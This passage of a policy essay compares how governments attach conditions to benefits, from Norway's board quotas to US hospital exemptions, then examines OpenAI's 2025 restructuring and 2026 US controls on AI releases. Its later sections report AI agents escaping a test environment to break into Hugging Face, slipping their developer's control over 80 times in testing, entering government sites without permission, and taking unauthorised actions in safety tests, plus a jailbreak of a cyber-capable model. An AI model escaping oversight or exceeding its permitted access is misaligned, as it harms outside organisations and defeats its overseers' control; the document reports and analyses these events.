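The estimated long-run effect on Tobin's Q was not significant when five state-controlled companies were excluded. Four of them already met the quota in 2002, and they came through the financial crisis well because the state gave them better access to capital.

David Matsa and Amalia Miller found that listed companies' yearly return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to similar private companies. Eckbo and colleagues got a similar result for the same years, but the whole fall came in 2008, and the effect disappeared when they extended the data to 2013.

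Eckbo has since said that the reform "did not appear to impose any costs", according to *Stock market data undermine myths about female board members*, an article from NHH, the business school where one of his co-authors works. That goes slightly further than the results, which cannot rule out an effect too small to detect. *Mandatory Gender Balance and Board Independence* (Bøhren and Staubo, 2016) still found that the reform was associated with lower company value. The average share of independent directors rose from 46% to 67%, and the small, young companies that had to change most lost the most value. But these companies differ from large ones in many other ways, including how they fare in a financial crisis. A loss of the size that Ahern and Dittmar reported now looks unlikely.

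### What it did for other women

Supporters hoped that women on boards would help other women rise. Marianne Bertrand and three fellow economists tested this with Norwegian records of individual careers and earnings. The women who joined boards after the quota were better qualified than those who served before it, and the pay gap between male and female directors narrowed. But the economists found no significant improvement in other women's average earnings or in their chances of reaching a top job. NBER's *Corporate Board Quotas and Labor Market Outcomes for Women* notes that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

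The quota may have covered too few companies to affect many careers, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Women on the board of directors*, which describes ASAs as a small and declining fraction of Norwegian companies.

### The quota for private companies

In 2023 Norway decided to extend the quota in stages to larger private limited companies (ASs). Brønnøysund Register Centre's *New rules for gender balance on boards* gives the first deadline as the end of 2024, for companies with yearly revenue above 100 million kroner. Companies with more than 50 employees followed in June 2025, and those with more than 30 in June 2026. The quota does not apply to boards with two members, which an AS may have.

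Ro, Lea and colleagues (2026), journalists at the business newspaper E24, downloaded the official board records of every company covered and counted the men and women. A month before the first deadline, 49% of the companies had too many men. By May 2025 the number in breach had fallen to 1,187, of which 710 had no women directors. But 570 companies had complied by shrinking their boards, the great majority from three directors to two. The trade minister instead emphasised the 1,800 companies that had acted. If that figure is right, nearly a third of them had complied by removing directors. The owner of Megaflis, a retail chain, instead added his wife and three children to the board.

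In November 2025, about 900 of the 11,000 companies then covered by the quota were still in breach. The records can lag behind real changes, and the journalists could not establish every company's motive for shrinking its board, but these problems are unlikely to explain most of the totals.

*What Do Corporate Boards Do?*, by Blandhol, Huitfeldt and Schreiner, found that about a sixth of the non-compliant ASs with at least three directors had boards of 40–60% women within a year. This range is stricter than the law, which accepts one woman on a board of three.

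Forced dissolution remains the final penalty, but it depends on someone noticing the breach. Auditors should refuse to approve the accounts of a company whose board is unlawful, but many evidently approved them. The companies register checks a board only when the company reports a change to the board and ticks a box saying that the quota applies, so it may never check a company that keeps the same all-male board. The register already holds the directors' names and, for most of them, their sex, so the state could find most breaches the way the journalists did.

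### Governance questions on charities' tax returns

American charities faced much weaker pressure. In May 2007 Senators Max Baucus and Chuck Grassley told the Treasury that they kept finding poor governance behind charities' problems. ICNL's *Good Governance Practices for 501(c)(3) Organizations* quotes their suggestion that Form 990, the annual return most larger charities file with the IRS, could focus attention on governance. Since the 2008 tax year, charities filing the form have had to report whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, a policy protecting whistleblowers and a policy on keeping documents. The form states that tax law does not require these policies. A charity can answer "no" and keep its exemption, but the return is public, so donors and journalists can see the answer.

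It is hard to measure how many charities adopted policies because of the redesigned form. The previous version already asked about conflict-of-interest policies, but earlier returns give no baseline for the new questions on whistleblowers and documents. Urban Institute's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* reports that about half of the charities surveyed in 2005, all with yearly receipts of at least $25,000, had a written conflict-of-interest policy. Any later rise could also reflect the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, after which Congress made it a crime for any organisation, including a charity, to punish certain whistleblowers or destroy evidence.

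Donors seem to favour charities that report good governance. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations*, studied 10,846 organisations from 2008 to 2010. They grouped answers on the IRS's Form 990 into seven aspects of governance and found that charities scoring well on most of them received more donations, after allowing for factors such as size. But a charity that is good at raising money may also be good at filling in forms, and one that hopes for a large grant may adopt policies to get it. Either would link policies to donations even if donors never looked at the form.

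Charities report on Form 990 whether they have discovered a significant diversion of assets, meaning that someone took or used them without authority. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman also studied these diversions, using a sample of 1,528 charities from 2008 to 2012. They matched each charity that reported a diversion with a similar one that did not, and compared them on eleven measures of governance. Diversions were less common at charities that had an independent audit and at those whose board reviewed the return before filing.

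These results do not prove that audits prevent theft, because a careful board may both hire an auditor and choose honest staff. But the data include only thefts that a charity discovered and admitted. Audits help to uncover theft, so well-audited charities should report a larger share of it, and the true link between audits and honesty could be stronger than the study found. Having someone examine the accounts could plausibly do more than having a policy, much as American employers promoted more women and Black managers when they made someone responsible for doing so.

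### Free care at tax-exempt hospitals

Most American hospitals are charities exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Elizabeth Plummer, Mariana Socal and Ge Bai estimated in 2024 that the exemption was worth about $37 billion to these hospitals in 2021. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added conditions to the exemption in section 501(r). A hospital must have a written financial-assistance policy, publicise it widely, and make reasonable efforts to find out whether a patient qualifies before suing or taking other severe steps to collect a bill. It may not charge qualifying patients more than it generally receives for insured patients. It must also assess the health needs of its area every three years.

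The law does not specify who must qualify for help or how much free care a hospital must give. A hospital whose policy covers very few people can therefore still comply fully with the law.

Free care does not appear to have risen. Derek Jenkins and Vivian Ho found that non-profit hospitals' profits and cash reserves grew between 2012 and 2019, while their spending on free care did not. Bai and colleagues found that in 2018 non-profit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 of their expenses on free care, while for-profit hospitals, which have no tax exemption to protect, spent $3.80.

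The comparison over time is difficult because the same law gave millions of people insurance, so fewer patients needed free care. David Dranove, Craig Garthwaite and Christopher Ody found that in the states that expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, the cost of care that patients did not pay for fell from 4.1% to 3.1% of hospitals' operating costs. Free care might have fallen further without the new rules. The comparison between for-profit and non-profit hospitals avoids this problem, but the two types tend to serve different areas.

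Hospitals' tax returns provide more direct evidence that some did not apply their policies on free or discounted care. Kaiser Health News examined the returns in 2019 and found that 45% of non-profit hospital organisations were routinely billing patients whose incomes were low enough to qualify.

The IRS must review each tax-exempt hospital's benefits to its community at least every three years, but it rarely revokes an exemption. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 30 hospitals that kept their exemption in 2016 despite reporting no spending on such benefits. The IRS told the auditors in 2020 that it had not revoked any hospital's exemption for insufficient benefits in the previous ten years. It did revoke one in 2017 because the hospital had not properly published its health-needs assessment. That hospital was a government body and told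 the IRS that it did not need the exemption.

In 2024 North Carolina tried a more specific condition, offering hospitals higher Medicaid payments if they cancelled old medical debts and gave discounts to patients below a set income. All 99 eligible hospitals accepted these terms, which section 501(r) had never imposed. In October 2025 the governor, Josh Stein, announced that the programme had cancelled more than $6.5 billion of debt for over 2.5 million people. That figure is the face value of the bills. It greatly overstates what the hospitals gave up, because they would never have collected many of those bills.

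### Medicare and the segregated hospitals

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65, began paying hospitals on 1 July 1966. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 applied to this money, so a hospital had to desegregate before it could join. Many southern hospitals still put Black patients in separate wards or turned them away, and refused to let Black doctors treat patients. Medicare offered these hospitals reliable payment for elderly patients, many of whom had struggled to pay their bills.

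The government set up an Office of Equal Health Opportunity in early 1966 and staffed it largely with people borrowed from other health agencies. Hospitals reported on their patients and staff by race, and inspectors visited those whose answers raised doubts. The inspectors checked whether Black and white patients shared rooms and whether Black doctors could admit patients. David Barton Smith's history *The Power to Heal* describes how Black hospital workers and local civil rights groups told inspectors what was really happening. Smith estimates that nearly 1,000 hospitals desegregated in less than four months.

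The hospitals changed much faster than the private schools that kept their tax exemptions by publishing a notice. However, the estimate counts hospitals that satisfied the inspectors in 1966 and does not measure how they treated Black patients later. In 1963, a federal appeal court had ruled against segregation in hospitals built with federal money, so some hospitals were already under pressure to change.

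Economists have studied infant deaths to find out whether certification improved Black patients' health. Medicare did not pay for babies' care, but a hospital that wanted Medicare payments had to admit Black patients of all ages. In a 2006 paper on the rural South and Mississippi, Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone found that Black infant mortality fell sharply after the mid-1960s, especially from pneumonia and diarrhoea, which hospitals can treat. They estimated that desegregation saved 5,000 to 7,000 Black infants from 1965 to 1975.

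Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reached a different conclusion in 2020. They compared counties in five Deep South states according to when a local hospital was certified. Gaining a certified hospital had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and white infant mortality, although it may have led a few Black mothers to give birth in hospital instead of at home with a midwife. They thought these results were consistent with accounts that describe the desegregation campaign as largely cosmetic.

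The two papers' results differ partly because they measure different things. Almond and colleagues focused on places and causes of death where access to a hospital should have mattered most. But federal anti-poverty programmes were expanding in the same places at the same time and could explain some of the improvement. Anderson and colleagues' method handles this problem better, because a programme that reached every county at once would not affect a comparison based on certification dates. But their method depends on those dates marking a real change in access. If a newly certified hospital still discouraged Black families, or if families had already been travelling to an integrated hospital in the next county, certification would show little effect even if desegregation itself saved lives.

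The later paper covers more states and gives good reason to doubt that certification alone saved thousands of infants, but it does not show that integrated care had no benefit.

### Why some conditions changed more than others

| Condition | What an organisation could lose | What an official could see | Who checked | Change in what the condition required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's quota for ASAs | The company itself, or its stock market listing if it changed form | The names on the board | The companies register | All the remaining companies complied |
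| Norway's quota for ASs | The company itself, after several warnings | The names on the board | Auditors, and the register in some cases | About 8% still in breach after almost a year, and at least 570 boards shrunk |
| Form 990 questions | Some donors' confidence | The charity's own answers | Hardly anyone | Unknown |
| Free care at hospitals | A valuable tax exemption, though rarely in practice | A written policy | The IRS, mostly from documents | Policies required, but no clear rise in free care |
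| Medicare certification | Payment for elderly patients | Who shared rooms and wards | Inspectors and local informants | Nearly 1,000 hospitals desegregated within months |

The size of the benefit mattered most where an organisation could not get it any other way. Listed Norwegian companies stayed and complied because only an ASA could use the stock exchange. The hospitals' exemption was also worth billions but had little effect on free care, because the IRS almost never revoked it and the law did not say how much care was enough. A large benefit gives a government influence only if an organisation expects to lose it for a specific failure.

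Organisations could pretend to comply more easily when the required change was hard to see. Anyone can count two names on a board of five, or Black and white patients in a shared room, but a hospital's financial-assistance policy doesn't show how many patients it turned down. Organisations can still avoid a visible requirement if the rule has a threshold, as some Norwegian companies did by cutting their boards to two directors.

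Inspection had the clearest effect in 1966, when officials visited hospitals and used information from people who worked there. Inspectors had an unusual advantage because payments had not yet begun, and a hospital that failed its inspection did not receive them. The IRS, by contrast, has to take an exemption away from a hospital that already depends on it.

These comparisons cannot separate the effects of the three factors, since Medicare had all of them and the Form 990 questions had almost none. They also measure whether organisations met the condition, which is easier than achieving its purpose. Norway brought many more women onto company boards without any detectable benefit to women in lower positions, and economists still disagree about whether certifying southern hospitals saved Black infants' lives.

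## Charity law and the governance of OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit corporation in Delaware. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2025, two state governments were able to set terms for how OpenAI runs itself because of its charitable status.

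### How a charity came to control a business

As a non-profit, OpenAI found it hard to raise capital and could not pay employees in shares, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary under the non-profit's control. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

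In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. A *public benefit corporation* would have run the business. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have done charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief legal officers, could object. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

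Opting out was much harder for OpenAI than for the clubs described earlier, because a charity cannot leave charity law and keep its assets. Burning Tree, by contrast, could give up its tax break and keep its golf course. Delay also put funding at risk, because investors led by the Japanese firm SoftBank had made a large part of a $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring.

OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, and with non-profit groups, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. Under the revised plan, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control the new company, OpenAI Group. Bonta's office signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object, so neither had to test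 the extent of their powers in court.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The table lists the main terms of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware secured largely the same commitments.

| Term | Kind of condition | What is hard to check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes OpenAI's charter of principles | Rule text | Whether the principles affect decisions |
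| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Rule text, aimed at conduct | Directors' real reasons |
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Structure | Whether it would remove one against the company's wishes |
| The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair does not sit on the company's board | Structure | How much staff and information it has |
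| The committee can require safety measures and halt a release | Structure | How often it does so |
| Independent directors form a majority of the company's board | Structure | Whether their business ties affect their judgement |
| Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | Structure | Little, since the names are public |
| Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Procedure | Whether it changes anything |
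| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes | Procedure | Changes that fall outside the list |
| The company reports publicly each year on progress towards its mission | Procedure | What the report leaves out |
| OpenAI continues to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Nearest to a result | Almost everything, since the term sets no standard |

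The committee's powers matter most. It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can stop a release that the company's risk thresholds would permit. But the memorandum defines those powers partly by referring to a September 2024 board decision. That decision was still unpublished in November 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners including a former OpenAI employee.

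The memorandum requires almost no specific outcomes. While reviewing the restructuring, Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that OpenAI should decide how to make its chatbot safer. "We're interested in the outcome," he said (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). The memorandum does nearly the opposite, specifying who sits on which board but not how safe a model must be or what OpenAI must prevent. This focus on governance is understandable, because charity law gives an attorney general authority over how a charity's directors behave, and there was no agreed measure of a safe AI model to put in a contract.

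### What the attorneys general can see and do

Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must also supply "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. But the memorandum gives the state no general right to inspect records or read the safety committee's minutes, and it does not explicitly require OpenAI to report safety incidents. Jennings said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) that she expected the safety expert among the independent directors to report any problem immediately, so she was relying partly on that director's sense of duty.

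No outside reviewer checks compliance regularly. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to examine changes that require 21 days' notice. These are a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the Foundation's rights over it, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Moving out of state is a familiar way to escape oversight, and the notice requirement gives California warning of it. The attorney general cannot veto any of these changes and would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop one.

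Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines and does not specify what the court may order. Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he kept all his other legal powers. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also act against Foundation directors who neglected their duty to the mission, for instance by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

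The states gave up their strongest leverage when they let the restructuring proceed. The Federal Reserve could keep its asset cap on Wells Fargo until it was satisfied, but Bonta has no similar restriction to maintain. Asking a judge to undo the restructuring would be a drastic step, since investors and employees now own about three-quarters of the company.

The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, but some of its protections could still lapse. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, and its power over directors lasts only while it holds them. The Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. Giving up these shares is not on the list of changes that require notice, although it would presumably count as a change of control.

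### Whether the Foundation really controls the company

Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the non-profit's control had already failed. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, when the board dismissed and reinstated Altman. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing the company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal.

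*Not For Private Gain* explained in more detail how the Foundation could have formal control without using it. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A director who owes loyalty to the mission in one meeting and partly to shareholders in the next may find it hard to keep the two apart. The annual training is meant to address this, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it. If the directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint the company's board would mostly protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft.

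Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote under the company's certificate of incorporation, though other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The company's board decides which of its members count as independent. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed.

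Yet the same campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan. Under that plan, the non-profit would have been an ordinary minority shareholder, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business. Under the final deal, the Foundation can block a release, and the company's certificate of incorporation contains the rule that puts the mission first on safety. The Foundation also received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, compared with a reported $30 billion under discussion in January 2025. Bartlett told CalMatters that the deal was meant to give the safety committee a "pretty active role".

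The agreement improves on the 2024 plan, but that is a low standard. The old board had more legal power than the Foundation has now, and it still could not dismiss a chief executive whom most of the staff supported. The agreement protects the Foundation's powers from formal dilution, but does much less to help directors use those powers when employees and investors disagree with them.

### Board changes and business ties in 2026

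The clearest effect so far is on the membership of the Foundation's board. In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company, which increased the overlap between them. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then advised the US government on testing AI models. On the company's board he is only a non-voting observer. The announcement linked his appointment to the commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general.

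OpenAI appointed Christiano seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who serves only the Foundation. California's text specifies a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's version does not. Even OpenAI's critics accept that he met the requirement. He was not an obviously deferential choice, as Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

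*OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' audit of the agreement's first year, points out that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve it alone. It also lists business ties that emerged in Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not ban such deals, so the contract alone does not show a breach. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the trial.

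*OpenAI Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams over about two years, the last shortly before its most serious known security incident. The memorandum does not oblige the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, although the paper says it does. This is one of the memorandum's larger gaps, because OpenAI could keep the committee exactly as agreed while cutting the teams whose work the committee needs to judge a model.

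### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

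The agreement's most specific safety power, halting a release, could not have stopped this attack because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, so it could have asked how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents. If it did ask, the monitoring was still inadequate.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company. In his complaint, he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and putting growth ahead of safety, and alleges that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than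 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

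The lawsuit is poor evidence that the 2025 terms gave Bonta much extra power. The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses that were never charities. States that had no agreement with OpenAI also demanded answers about the attack, as the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows. The regular meetings may have helped Bonta's staff understand the company, but he still needed subpoenas, and he says even those did not get him the full record.

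If the allegation about growth is true, it could also matter under the agreement, which allows directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety. But that rule binds directors, so Bonta would have to show that they made or knowingly accepted the decisions, which would be difficult without the committee's records.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set and for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

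The safety committee exists to make decisions like this, and Christiano had joined it less than three weeks earlier. But OpenAI publicly credited its own researchers and safety standards, and neither news report mentions the committee. The company also had other reasons for caution. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, Bonta was investigating the company, and its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

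OpenAI has not publicly attributed any blocked or delayed release to the committee since the agreement. The committee may have influenced decisions privately, and managers may hold back a model because they expect the committee to object. A dated record of each model the committee reviewed, what it asked for and what the company then did would help to show whether the committee affects releases. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general in 2025 to require this kind of documentation for important safety decisions, but the memorandum does not require it.

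## Export licences and release approvals already used on AI companies

Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's governance because it began as a charity. Most AI developers did not begin that way, but they need other government permissions. They may need an export licence to serve foreign customers, a permit to build a data centre or, in China, clearance to offer a chatbot to the public. A government can use these permissions to change how a company runs itself, or only to decide when a product is released and who gets it. In 2026 the US government mostly used them to control release dates and customers.

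### Voluntary review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order cut this to 30.

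The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told the Treasury and the security agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

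The order does not address a developer's board, staff or safety procedures. Its requirements on confidentiality and insider risk protect the developer's model while officials have access to it. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section. The Commerce Department already had power over exports under other laws, and used it ten days later.

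### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

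*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable to get past its safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he was right, the government had good reason to hurry. Hostile intelligence services could have used the model as soon as they learned the jailbreak, and a letter to one company takes effect at once, whereas a new regulation can take months.

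Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that several weaker models found the same flaws in tests, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but officials could have repeated them. Rozenshtein also noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if the concern was purely technical. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over limits on military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls.

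The legal basis was doubtful too. The Commerce Department had used an *"is informed" letter*, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work).

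Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release of technology. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department's best answer may be that access allows *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But the essay points out that giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

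A user of the models sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which presumably left the court little to decide. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated.

### What Anthropic changed

On 26 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models.

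By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was also creating a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

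The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made some of this a continuing obligation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to his letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

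Most of these changes concern the product or the government's access to it. The monitoring team and the joint research staff do alter how Anthropic organises some of its work. But the published terms do not change who at the company decides to release a model, who can overrule that decision, or what the board must know. The controls may not have caused all of the changes, since Anthropic described some of its commitments as continuing earlier work with the government.

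Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but had good reason to settle. It stood to lose all its customers for its two newest models, while complying meant retraining a classifier, which took some staff time and annoyed some programmers. The settlement was also quick because a developer can retrain a classifier in two weeks, whereas Wells Fargo had to rebuild its working processes.

Unlike the Federal Reserve's order to Wells Fargo, the letter of 12 June to Anthropic set no conditions for lifting the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly explained lifting them by saying the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could learn very little from that explanation about what it would need to do to have similar controls lifted.

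### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

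OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company did not want this release process to become the norm, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The administration gave its approval on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

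The request therefore delayed the general release by 13 days and determined who had the model in the meantime. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the government asked it to change its internal rules. OpenAI described extensive safeguards, including 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attempts to break them, but it had done that work before the preview.

### The unpublished August framework

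The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and went through it with companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The executive order had classified the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the White House did not have to share everything that was unclassified.

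Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers models that are closed (the developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds that companies should submit nearly finished versions of their models, and that officials from several agencies review them.

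One reported term would restrict a developer's internal use of its own model. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the model would have to stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's employees would have only limited access to it. This matters because a developer may use a powerful model internally for weeks before selling it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while their models were still in testing. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, after the institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards.

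But limiting access for up to 30 days before release would not cover most of the time a developer spends training and testing a model. The framework is also voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell whether any company has applied the limits.

Keeping the test secret is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise train its model to score below the threshold, but it is harder to justify hiding what a participating company must do. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, and others asked the president to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a concern that companies outside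 the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

### Whether this is licensing in all but name

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now does everything a licensing authority does. It sets the standard for a model and decides who can have it early and when the public can have it. On this view, OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think-tank is a persistent critic of President Trump, but critics on the right agree with it here. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

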